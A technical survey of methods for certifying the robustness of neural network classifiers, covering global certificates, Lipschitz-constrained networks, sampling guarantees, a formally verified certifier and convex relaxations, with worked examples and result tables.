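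A global query uses two copies of the network, which doubles the exponent in the number of activation patterns. If all 32 hidden neurons of a small network are unstable, the two copies have 64 binary variables and 2⁶⁴ patterns, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A local query on a much larger network that leaves 20 neurons unstable has 2²⁰ patterns, about a million. The global query has about 18 trillion times as many patterns, even though its network is smaller.

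These counts are upper limits on the work. Checking 2⁶⁴ patterns at a billion per second would take 585 years, yet Wang, Huang and Zhu solved a network with 32 hidden neurons exactly in 74 seconds. Solvers discard large groups of patterns at once, and many patterns cannot occur because the inputs of the two copies are so close together. The number they can discard varies by problem, so neuron counts alone are a poor predictor of running time.

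### Exact answers and upper bounds on output change

Wang, Huang and Zhu tested networks with two hidden layers that predict a car's fuel consumption. They ran everything on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory, with ε = 0.001. Reluplex, one of the two exact methods, comes from Katz and colleagues and searches for a violating pair by logical case analysis. (The caption of the results table swaps the two exact methods. The running text gives the order used here.)

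| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact mixed-integer program | Interleaved method | Exact output change | Certified output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | unknown | 0.0731 |

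The exact program took about 90 times as long with 32 neurons as with 16, and more than 1,000 times as long with 64 as with 32.

The interleaved method gives up exactness but keeps track of how far apart the two copies are at every neuron. Its benefit shows in a network with two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂),

with inputs between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1. Bounding each copy on its own puts h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 1.5, so the output also lies between 0 and 1.5 and the two outputs could differ by 1.5. This calculation has forgotten that the copies received almost the same input. Following the differences instead, each first-layer sum changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h₁ and h₂ also change by at most 0.15 each, and the output by at most 0.3. The true maximum is 0.2.

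For larger networks, Wang, Huang and Zhu apply this to a few layers at a time and keep exact constraints for only some of the neurons. On the same processor, they bounded the output changes of digit classifiers with 1,416 to 5,824 hidden neurons in 3.3 to 4.8 hours, for ε = 2/255. No exact value is available at this size, so they compared the bounds with the largest changes an attack could find around images in the data set. For one output of the largest network, the certified change was 1.521 and the attack reached 0.519, so the true value lies between the two.

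*A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes GROCET, which moves the calculation to an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics processor. GROCET tightened the bound from 1.521 to 1.412 in 2.8 hours. It also ran on two classifiers for CIFAR-10 colour images, the larger of which has 10,816 hidden neurons and took 28 hours. For ε = 0.001, GROCET proved that two of the larger network's scores could change by at most 848 and 867, but the attack changed them by only about 1.1. These bounds guarantee an unchanged class only for predictions that lead by hundreds of points. Training a network of the same design to keep the bounds low reduced them to 56 and 70, still far above any change the attack found.

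### Narrower questions allow larger exact searches

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, often determines the smallest threshold τ almost exactly on networks with up to 2,077 neurons. They gave it three hours per problem on a server with two AMD EPYC processors, 2 TB of memory and eight A100 GPUs. The table shows averages over pairs of classes when every pixel may change by up to 0.05. The bounds are percentages of the highest margin any input can reach.

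| Data | Neurons | Lower bound on τ | Upper bound on τ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 57% | 58% | 3.9 min |
| Handwritten digits | 550 | 23% | 44% | 180 min |
| Handwritten digits | 2,077 | 25% | 25% | 4.9 min |
| Clothing | 550 | 30% | 59% | 178 min |

The network with 2,077 neurons was much easier than the two with 550, and far easier than the 64-neuron network on which the exact program of Wang, Huang and Zhu ran out of time. Better hardware can explain only part of this. VHAGaR checks whether one given class can turn into another, which excludes many activation patterns from the start. It also runs an attack first to get a good lower bound, and adds constraints wherever it can prove that a neuron's value in one copy equals or exceeds its value in the other.

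These added constraints help most when the perturbation touches few pixels. If the attacker blackens a small square, every first-layer neuron that takes no input from the square has the same value in both copies, so the pair needs one binary variable instead of two. For a 3-by-3-pixel square and the 550-neuron digit network, the plain program only narrowed τ to between 4% and 24% in its three hours. With the added constraints, the solver found τ to be 9% in less than a minute.

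### Why the published limits disagree

Papers on global verification give very different figures for the largest network that can be certified. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) gives a few dozen neurons, Blohm and colleagues give a few hundred parameters, and the GROCET paper gives several thousand neurons. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the figures' dates, their conditions and the kind of answer each method gives.

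| Year | Method | Condition | Answer | Largest network reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Exact program of Wang, Huang and Zhu | Output change | Exact | 32 neurons (64 unfinished after 24 h) |
| 2022 | Interleaved method of Wang, Huang and Zhu | Output change | Upper bound | 5,824 neurons |
| 2022 | GROCET | Output change | Upper bound | 10,816 neurons, with a bound too loose to use |
| 2022 | Benussi and colleagues | Individual fairness | Upper bound | 32 hidden units |
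| 2024 | Athavale and colleagues | Softmax confidence | Yes or no, from a satisfiability solver | 15 neurons |
| 2024 | Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | Margin, one class to another | Interval, often nearly exact | 2,077 neurons |
| 2026 | *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* | Softmax confidence | Proof or inconclusive | 500 neurons wide, or six layers of 50 |

The figure of a few dozen neurons applies to fairness programs that cover the whole domain. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* reports that Benussi and colleagues needed up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors for a network with 32 hidden units. Their method includes the program in training. This requires more computation, but in their experiments it improved the guarantees by orders of magnitude over a competing method.

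Blohm and colleagues measure network size in parameters, which outnumber neurons. A network with 10 inputs, 15 hidden neurons and 3 outputs has 213 parameters, so their limit of a few hundred is about right for the method of Athavale and colleagues. The same limit is too low for the method of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, because even their smallest digit network, with 784 input pixels and 20 hidden neurons, has about 8,000 parameters.

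The GROCET paper's figure of several thousand neurons is for the interleaved method, which only has to produce an upper bound. A method can always produce some upper bound if one as loose as 867 is acceptable, so network size means little unless the bound's tightness is reported with it.

The results from 2026 extend the range of sound but incomplete methods. *Differential Zonotopes* also handles up to 561 inputs. Its test cases include a particle classifier for detectors at CERN and a network that recognizes human activities from wearable sensors. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* reports tests on 817 problems, including aircraft collision avoidance and traffic signs. When a bound is too loose, its method splits the problem by whether a neuron's value is larger in the first copy or in the second. It solved more problems than methods that split on one copy's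 neuron at a time. GROCET already made the same kind of split in 2022, and the newer work adds a rule for choosing the neuron. Such a split cannot make the method complete, because even if the value entering a ReLU is known to be larger by 0.1 in one copy, the outputs may differ by anything from 0 to 0.1, depending on whether the neuron is on.

### Worst cases that nobody will meet

An exact answer over the whole box can still have little use, because the worst input may never occur. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* gives the example of a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. A global fairness certificate fails if the model treats this applicant differently from a similar one, even if it is fair to everyone else. Training for such a certificate uses part of the model's flexibility to treat nonexistent applicants fairly.

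Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's measurements show that the worst case over all inputs can raise the threshold for a guarantee above the confidence of every image in the data set. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1, their 100-neuron digit network needed a threshold τ of 80% to 81% of the highest possible margin. The most confident image in the data set reached only 73%. These figures are averages over classes, but they mean that a typical guarantee for this network covers no image in the data set. For the 550-neuron digit network and shifts of one to three pixels in each direction, τ was 93% and the most confident image reached 30%. For the 2,077-neuron network and pixel changes of 0.05, τ was 25%, well below the 42% of the most confident image, so the guarantee covers at least some real digits.

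A smaller box can exclude some of the absurd inputs. In their driving study, Wang, Huang and Zhu gave each pixel of the camera image its own lower and upper limit. They proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead by at most 0.0568. The estimate was also off by up to 0.0730 on unperturbed images, for a total of 0.1298. A separate analysis of the controller had shown that the car stays safe if the total error is at most 0.14. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving with attacks of this size, the error never exceeded 0.14. With changes of 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

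However, 0.0730 is the largest error on the images in a data set, and no certificate covers it. If the network's distance estimate were off by more than 0.0832 on some unperturbed image outside that set, the total could exceed 0.14 and the safety proof would fail, even though the global certificate would still be correct.

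## Guarantees over all inputs by design or by sampling

The exact methods fail on larger networks because they search the activation patterns of an already trained network. Two other approaches avoid this search. The first trains the network so that a single number limits its sensitivity everywhere, and lets it decline to answer near a class boundary. The second takes any trained network, checks local robustness at many random inputs, and infers how rare failures are among the rest. Both work on networks with millions of parameters. Global guarantees therefore fail to scale only when all three of these are required: an arbitrary network, an answer at every input, and complete certainty.

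### An extra class for "no answer"

No useful classifier can keep its prediction the same under every small change to every input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) therefore separates the classes with a strip where the network abstains by outputting an extra class, ⊥. It requires any two inputs within a set distance of each other to receive the same class, unless at least one receives ⊥.

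Let sᵢ be the score of class i, let j be the class with the highest score, and let Kᵢ be an upper bound on how fast sᵢ can change per unit of movement anywhere in the input space. The abstain class gets the score

s_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [sᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε].

The network, called a GloRo Net, answers j if sⱼ is greater than s_⊥ and abstains otherwise.

In the small network from the first section, with distance measured by the largest coordinate change, the two scores have Lipschitz constants of 6 and 16. At (1, 0) the scores are 4 and −9. For ε = 0.5 the abstain score is −9 + 22 · 0.5 = 2, which is below 4, so the network predicts class 1. For ε = 0.6 the abstain score is 4.2, which is above 4, so the network abstains, although the class is stable for every shift below 1.

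An accepted input is locally robust because acceptance requires sⱼ to exceed every other sᵢ by more than (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε. Moving the input by at most ε raises sᵢ by at most Kᵢε and lowers sⱼ by at most Kⱼε, so sⱼ stays ahead. The global property follows from local robustness. If two accepted inputs are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε of both, so it has the same class as each, and the two inputs therefore share a class.

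The sum Kᵢ + Kⱼ is larger than necessary when two scores tend to rise and fall together. A second version of the formula replaces the sum with a bound on how fast the difference sⱼ − sᵢ can change, and the same proof works.

A network that always abstains also satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee is useful only if the network classifies real data. Training discourages abstention because the abstain class is never the correct label, so the ordinary classification loss penalizes the network whenever it abstains on a training image. To reduce that loss, the network has to widen its margins or lower its Lipschitz bound.

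### When a global bound is as good as a local one

Using local Lipschitz constants instead of a global one cannot raise the best verified accuracy achievable on a given data set. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a network f at radius ε on every point of a finite set S, then there is another function g that gives the same answers on S and whose single global constant certifies all of those points at ε. Local constants can still give stronger certificates for an ordinary network, because its steepest slope anywhere is usually far steeper than its slopes near the data.

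Suppose the input is a single number and S contains 0 and 10, with different classes. Let f equal −1 up to 4.9, rise linearly to 1 at 5.1, and stay there. Within distance 4 of either point f is flat, so the local constant certifies ε = 4. The global constant is 10, which certifies only 1/10 = 0.1. If we replace f with the straight line g(x) = (x − 5)/4, the slope is ¼ everywhere and the absolute value at both points is 1.25, so the global constant certifies a radius of 5.

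The general proof uses the same construction in any number of dimensions. By the midpoint argument, points in S with different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the boundary of the nearest-neighbour classifier on S is more than ε from every point in S. The function g is the signed distance to that boundary, divided by ε.

The theorem applies to a trained network only if training finds something like g and the program computes its Lipschitz constant tightly. The construction also memorizes the answers on S, and the proof does not guarantee that g is accurate on new images. The trained networks still fall short of the construction. On CIFAR-10, the product of layer norms gave an upper bound of 15.8 on the global Lipschitz constant, while a search found a slope of 11.0 and the average slope found near test images was 3.7. In the construction, all three would be equal. If 11.0 were the true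 constant, verified accuracy would rise from 58% to 64%.

### Accuracy and cost in 2021

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.141. A prediction counts towards certified accuracy if it is correct and certified at that radius. KW is a linear-programming method by Wong and colleagues (2018), and BCP is a method by Lee and colleagues (2020) that uses local Lipschitz bounds. Training time is the time per pass through the data multiplied by the number of passes.

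| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Training time | Time to certify 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 0% | 3.5 min | – |
| KW | 60.1% | 50.9% | 8.6 h | 42 min |
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 2.6 h | 5.8 s |
| GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | 1.5 h | 0.4 s |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1% | 64.2%, with high probability | – | 10.2 h |

The GloRo Net has about 111,000 hidden neurons, while the exact program for output change failed to finish on a network with 64. Certification takes almost no extra computation because the Lipschitz bound is the same for every image, so one run of the network gives both the answer and the certificate. For the ordinary network, the same bound is about ten million and certifies no images. Two other methods that constrain the layers directly did about as well as GloRo, with 58.7% and 59.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset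 with 200 classes, GloRo certified 22.4% of the test images.

Certified accuracy at a single radius ε also gives a certificate over a Wasserstein ball, as the certified distances did in the two-point example, because an order-1 budget of ρ can move at most a fraction ρ/ε of the data by ε or more. Without its abstain class, the CIFAR-10 network is therefore right on at least 58.4% − 10% = 48.4% of any distribution within ρ = 0.0141 of the test set. The guaranteed accuracy falls to zero at about ρ = 0.082. Using each image's own certified radius would strengthen the guarantee with little extra computation.

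### Lipschitz-trained networks in 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly builds networks whose Lipschitz constant, L, is 1 by construction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, gives the certified Euclidean radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 L. The √2 appears because moving the vector of scores by a distance t changes the difference between any two scores by at most √2 t. The certificate shows that a prediction is stable but does not show that it is correct.

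Dividing each weight matrix by its norm is an easy way to fix the constant at 1, but it is harder to keep the network from becoming much flatter than the bound allows. If each of 20 layers passes on only 90% of a useful difference between two inputs, 12% of it remains after the last layer, and the margins shrink accordingly. Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector. ReLUs also lose information, so Leino and colleagues replaced them with MinMax units, which sort pairs of values, and gained several percentage points of verified accuracy.

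*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes BRONet-L, which classifies 81.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 70.6% at radius 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. A 2024 paper by Hu, Leino and others reported a higher certified accuracy of 78.1% at radius 36/255.

The largest models are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones brought little improvement. The LipNeXt models for ImageNet, the standard large photo collection, have one to two billion parameters and improve certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. Hu and colleagues report that the gains had not levelled off at this size.

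Two changes made this scale practical. The first is that LipNeXt moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, whereas earlier methods recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step, which is slow. An exact move requires a matrix exponential, but the steps in a large model are so small that a few terms of the exponential's series are enough, and a correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error. The second change replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of some features by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that, for convolutions applied to one channel at a time with wrap-around edges, only a shift (possibly with a change of sign) preserves all distances. LipNeXt has no attention layers because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound.

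Constrained layers are now routine. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, runs them on ImageNet about 10% slower than ordinary convolutions. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the library to build a network that labels every pixel of an image.

Size is thus no longer the obstacle, but the certified radii remain small. The usual benchmark allows every pixel value to change by up to 8/255, and covering it requires a radius of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. Under an attack with this 8/255 limit, BRONet-L is 21.0% accurate, while the best networks trained with interval bounds have a certified accuracy of 35.3%.

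### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published GloRo code, all of which can make it certify inputs that are not robust.

The most serious flaw made the Lipschitz bound too small for layers with small weights, because the code added a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved one layer's weights in an ordinary digit classifier while doubling those of the next, which leaves the answers unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682. A second flaw made the code certify,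 at every radius, any input whose scores are all equal, such as (0, 0) in the small network. The third was that rounding could turn a tiny Lipschitz constant into zero.

Even without these mistakes, the power method, the standard way to compute a matrix norm, is unsafe for certification. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures the stretching, so its estimates approach the norm from below. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces M by MᵀM, then takes the square root of the sum of squared entries and undoes the repeated squaring. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2, the power method started at (1, 1) gives 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997, while Gram iteration gives 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Stopping the power method early can therefore make a certificate invalid, while stopping Gram iteration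 early only makes it looser.

They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. The verifier proved that whenever the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, every input that produces those scores keeps its class under all changes of Euclidean length up to ε. The proof covers the code for the norms, the square roots and the final comparison. It takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of matrix norms.

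The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which excludes all the large models above.

| Data | Hidden neurons | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,024 | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 min |
| Clothing | 1,664 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 h |

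The program computes the bounds once per network and then takes about 8 milliseconds per prediction. Certified accuracy is at most 0.22 percentage points below the unverified code's result for the same networks, so the proof barely loosens the bounds. The figure for CIFAR-10 is low because the type of network is simple.

The certifier calculates with exact fractions, but its theorem also assumes that the scores it receives are exact, and a deployed network's scores are rounded. Tobler and colleagues leave this gap to future work, which would have to bound the network's rounding error.

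### Sampling inputs and checking each one

Blohm and colleagues leave the network unchanged and draw random inputs from the data distribution. For each input, they record the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the predicted class, and the local radius r, which is the distance to the nearest input with another class. An input is a counterexample if its confidence is at least a threshold τ but its radius is below a required radius r₀.

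For one fixed pair (r₀, τ) the reasoning is elementary. If counterexamples made up a share η or more of all inputs, s independent draws would miss them all with probability at most (1 − η)ˢ. With η = 0.0001, about 53,000 draws push this below 0.5%. The method has to cover all pairs at once, however, because nobody knows in advance which radius the network achieves at which confidence. On a plot of radius against confidence, the counterexamples for each pair fill a quarter-plane, and a sample that hits every quarter-plane of probability η or more is called an η-net. A random sample is one with probability at least 1 − α/2 if

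s ≥ (2 / (η ln 2)) · [ln(2/α) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sη/8))].

The factor 2 before ln(2s) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the quarter-planes, a measure of how many different subsets of points a family of shapes can pick out. Since s appears on both sides, one solves for it numerically. For η = 0.0001 and α = 0.01, s is 989,534, about 19 times as many draws as for a single pair. The formula does not depend on the size of the image or the network, though both affect how long each local check takes.

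If the sample contains no counterexample for (r₀, τ), counterexamples make up less than η of all inputs. The remaining α/2 is used to estimate how common confident predictions are. If at least a fraction m of all inputs have confidence τ or more, counterexamples make up less than η/m of those confident inputs. For m = 0.01, this bound is 1%.

This gives a guarantee about inputs outside the sample. Suppose the smallest radius among sampled inputs with confidence of at least 90% is 0.02. Then, with 99% probability over the draw of the sample, fewer than 1% of new inputs with confidence of at least 90% have a radius below 0.02. The 1% is an average over the whole group, so inputs with exactly 90% confidence may fall below 0.02 more often. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, and an attacker who picks the starting image violates that assumption.

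If the local check is a verifier, the guarantee also holds for the true radius, but if it is an attack, the guarantee covers only the failures that attack would find. Blohm and colleagues used a verifier on digit classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters, with 31,635 samples and a limit of 5% instead of the stricter 1%. The largest classifier took about four hours. For CIFAR-10 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters, they used an attack, which took up to five hours. Because they used an attack, the results for these networks are not certificates in the strict sense.

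Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks and compared the predictions with 10,000 test images each time. The test images agreed with the guarantee in 211 runs. The other 19 runs (8%) did not, which is well above the 1% that α allows, although a test on 10,000 images is itself noisy. The likely reason is that the samples were validation images with added Gaussian noise, because a million independent images were not available. They trace most of the violations to particular networks and data splits, and without those groups 5 of 180 runs violate the guarantee.

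They also prove a version for a changed distribution. If no event's probability changes by more than Λ, the limit η/m becomes (η + Λ)/(m − Λ). With the values above, Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.01 leaves no guarantee. Like the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Λ does not account for the distance between inputs. Shifting every image in a finite data set by an imperceptible amount gives Λ = 1 but a tiny Wasserstein distance, so the sampled guarantee does not carry over to a Wasserstein ball.

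### Random perturbations are a weaker test

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) randomizes the perturbations as well as the inputs. It draws images of one class, applies random changes to each, and estimates how often the network's confidence in that class stays nearly the same. Even with a score of 99.9%, every image could have an adversarial example nearby, because a random change is seldom in the worst direction.

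On a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 800,000 parameters, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. Each class was tested with 100 images and took less than 21 minutes to compute. Levy and colleagues conclude that airplanes are significantly more robust, but their error bound does not support this, because it allows an error of 5 percentage points and the classes differ by at most about 0.4. The airplane images also all showed the Airbus A320.

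The error bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a known range for the individual scores. Levy and colleagues assume a range of five standard deviations either side of the mean because the values look normally distributed, but the only range known for certain is 0 to 1. With that range and 100 images, the inequality guarantees only that the probability of the average being 5 points too high is at most 61%.

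### Choosing what to give up

A developer who can still train the network can get a guarantee that holds with certainty over all inputs, but the network will abstain near the decision boundaries and lose some accuracy on clean images. An auditor who receives a finished network usually cannot get this guarantee, because the network's Lipschitz bound will be too large to certify anything. The auditor can instead sample inputs and check them with a verifier. This leaves the network and its answers unchanged, but the resulting guarantee is not certain and covers only most inputs from one distribution. gRoMA also does not cover the worst case around each input, so its score measures average behaviour and cannot replace a certificate.

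## Convex relaxations: what is given up for speed

Verifiers that check one input at a time seldom compute an exact answer for a large network. Most replace the set of values that the hidden units can take with a larger, convex set that is easy to optimize over. This makes them fast but incomplete, so they may fail to certify a network that is robust. The loss varies widely between relaxations. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that, for one digit classifier, one relaxation failed to certify 97% of the test images and a tighter one only 20%.

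### Why a larger set is safe but can fail

Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

s₁ = x₁ + x₂, s₂ = x₁ − x₂, z₁ = ReLU(s₁), z₂ = ReLU(s₂), output = z₁ + z₂.

When both units are on, the output is 2x₁. When only one is on, it is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. The largest possible output is therefore 2. If this output is the score of a wrong class and the correct class always scores 2.5, the network is robust on the whole square, and a verifier can prove it by showing that the output stays below 2.5.

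A relaxation keeps every true combination of x and z and adds some that no input produces. The maximum over this larger set is at least the true maximum, so a bound below 2.5 proves that the true maximum is also below 2.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this layer by layer for ReLU networks. If the set of values entering a layer contains all the true values, the weighted sums preserve this, and so does any relaxation that contains the whole graph of the ReLU.

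A bound above 2.5 is inconclusive, because the relaxation's maximum may lie at one of the added combinations. How far the bound exceeds 2 depends on which relationships between z₁, z₂ and the inputs the relaxation keeps.

### Five relaxations of the same network

Both s₁ and s₂ range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. Interval bounds use only the range of each unit. If s lies between l and u, then z lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). Here each z lies between 0 and 2, so the bound on the output is 4. The output cannot reach 4, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Interval bounds miss this because they ignore that both units depend on x₂.

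Linear bound propagation keeps that information by bounding each unit with linear functions of its input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the constraint for an unstable neuron as

αs ≤ z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is s/2 + 1. Adding the two upper lines gives x₁ + 2, in which x₂ cancels, so the bound is 3. The remaining excess comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. At the input (1, 0) both sums equal 1 and so do both units, but the lines allow 1.5 for each.

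The triangle relaxation imposes z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and the same upper line together, which enclose a triangle on a plot of z against s. A linear program then finds the largest output these constraints allow, which is also 3 here because only the upper lines limit it. The two methods can give different bounds when a later layer subtracts a unit. For example, over the same range of s, the true maximum of s/2 − z is 0. The triangle gives 0, but linear bound propagation gives 1 with α = 0 or α = 1. Choosing α = ½ also gives 0, and in general the best values of α recover the linear program's bound on the output if both methods use the same l and u.

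Products of variables can describe a ReLU exactly. As Raghunathan and colleagues note, z = ReLU(s) is equivalent to z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0. The last equation isn't convex. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep the triangle, introduce a new variable for each of a few selected products, and bound these variables. In the example, (1 − x₁)z₁ ≥ 0 and (2 − z₁)(1 + x₂) ≥ 0 give

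x₁z₁ ≤ z₁ and x₂z₁ ≤ 2 + 2x₂ − z₁.

When the first unit is on, z₁² = x₁z₁ + x₂z₁, and both sides are 0 when it is off. Adding the two bounds therefore gives z₁² ≤ 2 + 2x₂. The same steps give z₂² ≤ 2 − 2x₂. The squares add up to at most 4, so z₁ + z₂ is at most 2√2, about 2.83. Bounds on squares like these are second-order cone constraints, which specialized solvers handle efficiently. But the bound stays at 3 if the verifier includes only the products with x₁, or only those with x₂.

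The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues puts every product of two variables into one matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This means that its entries are the dot products of some list of vectors. In effect, each variable becomes a vector, whose value is its component along a fixed unit vector e. The equation z(z − s) = 0 now makes z perpendicular to z − s. This places z on a sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to s, so its largest possible value is (s·e + ‖s‖)/2. The output is therefore at most

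x₁·e + (‖x₁ + x₂‖ + ‖x₁ − x₂‖)/2.

Since x₁ and x₂ have length at most 1, the first term is at most 1. The squares of the other two lengths add up to at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. The bound is 1 + √2, about 2.41, the only one of the five below 2.5. It exceeds 2 because the relaxation allows x₂ to have length 1 but value 0, as if it were 1 and −1 at the same time.

The table uses d for the number of inputs, m for the number of hidden units and Q for the number of selected products.

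| Relaxation | Bound (true value 2) | Dependencies it keeps | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 4 | None between units | About two runs of the network |
| Linear bound propagation | 3 | Linear dependence on the inputs | One backward pass for each unit it bounds |
| Triangle | 3 | The same, with both lower limits at once | One linear program per wrong class |
| Second-order cone | 2.83 | Selected products | A cone program whose size grows with d + m + Q |
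| Semidefinite | 2.41 | All products together | A matrix with (1 + d + m)² entries |

The semidefinite matrix has about 1.65 million entries for a network with 784 input pixels and 500 hidden units. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image to solve the semidefinite program and 5 minutes to solve the linear one on a four-core processor.

### How the error grows

Depth compounds the error of interval bounds even when no neuron is unstable. Suppose each layer turns (p, q) into (p + q, p − q), with biases large enough to keep every unit active. Apart from the biases, two layers multiply both numbers by 2, so the true ranges double every two layers, while the widths of the interval bounds double at every layer. After ten layers the interval bounds are 32 times too wide, but linear bounds are still exact.

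Unstable neurons also loosen linear bounds. In the small network from the first section, with inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum of a₁ + 3a₂ is 6. Kwiatkowska and Zhang get 7 from linear bounds, and interval bounds give 8. An overestimated range makes the triangles in the next layer taller. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU at s = 0 is u|l|/(u + |l|), so widening a range from −2 to 2 into −4 to 4 increases the gap from 1 to 2.

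A wider network gives the relaxation more units to overestimate at once. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network with d inputs between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of m units, random weights of 1 or −1, and an output that sums the units. At the input 0 every unit is 0, but the triangle allows each to be d/2, so the linear program's bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the ratio of the linear program's bound to the semidefinite bound therefore grows at least as fast as √d. The true maximum is no larger than the semidefinite bound, so the linear program overestimates the true maximum by at least that factor.

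The size of the region determines how many neurons are unstable and how tall their triangles are. In the next table, each input to the two-unit network can move by up to r from the point (1, 0).

| r | True maximum | Triangle | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 |

Up to r = 0.5, both neurons are stable and the triangle bound is exact. Beyond that, the bound exceeds the true value by r − 0.5. Over the whole domain, nearly every neuron is unstable and its triangle has its full height. This looseness affects global certificates more than network depth or width does, because a global certificate can't be restricted to a smaller region. Splitting the domain into small boxes helps when there are two inputs, but halving each of 784 pixel ranges produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

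### The limit of treating each ReLU separately

If each constraint involves only one ReLU's input s and output z, no choice of lines can bring the bound for the two-unit network below 3. The triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph of the ReLU between −2 and 2. At (1, 0), the values z₁ = z₂ = 1.5 lie in both triangles, so every valid constraint of this kind allows them.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much this limit matters in practice. They brought the existing verifiers based on linear programs into one framework and computed the best bound it allows for ReLU networks. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time and covered ordinary and robustly trained networks for digits and CIFAR images. The best bounds did not significantly narrow the gap between the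 existing verifiers and attacks, so faster or cleverer ways to choose the lines would have helped little.

A gap between a certificate and an attack can come from a weak attack as well as a loose relaxation. Raghunathan and colleagues' results help separate the two explanations. They tested three digit classifiers on 1,000 images each, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1. The first network was trained to keep its gradients small, the second to keep its linear-programming bounds low, and the third on attacked images.

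| | Small gradients | Low linear-programming bounds | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors under attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Not certified, semidefinite | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Not certified, triangle | 97% | 22% | 100% |

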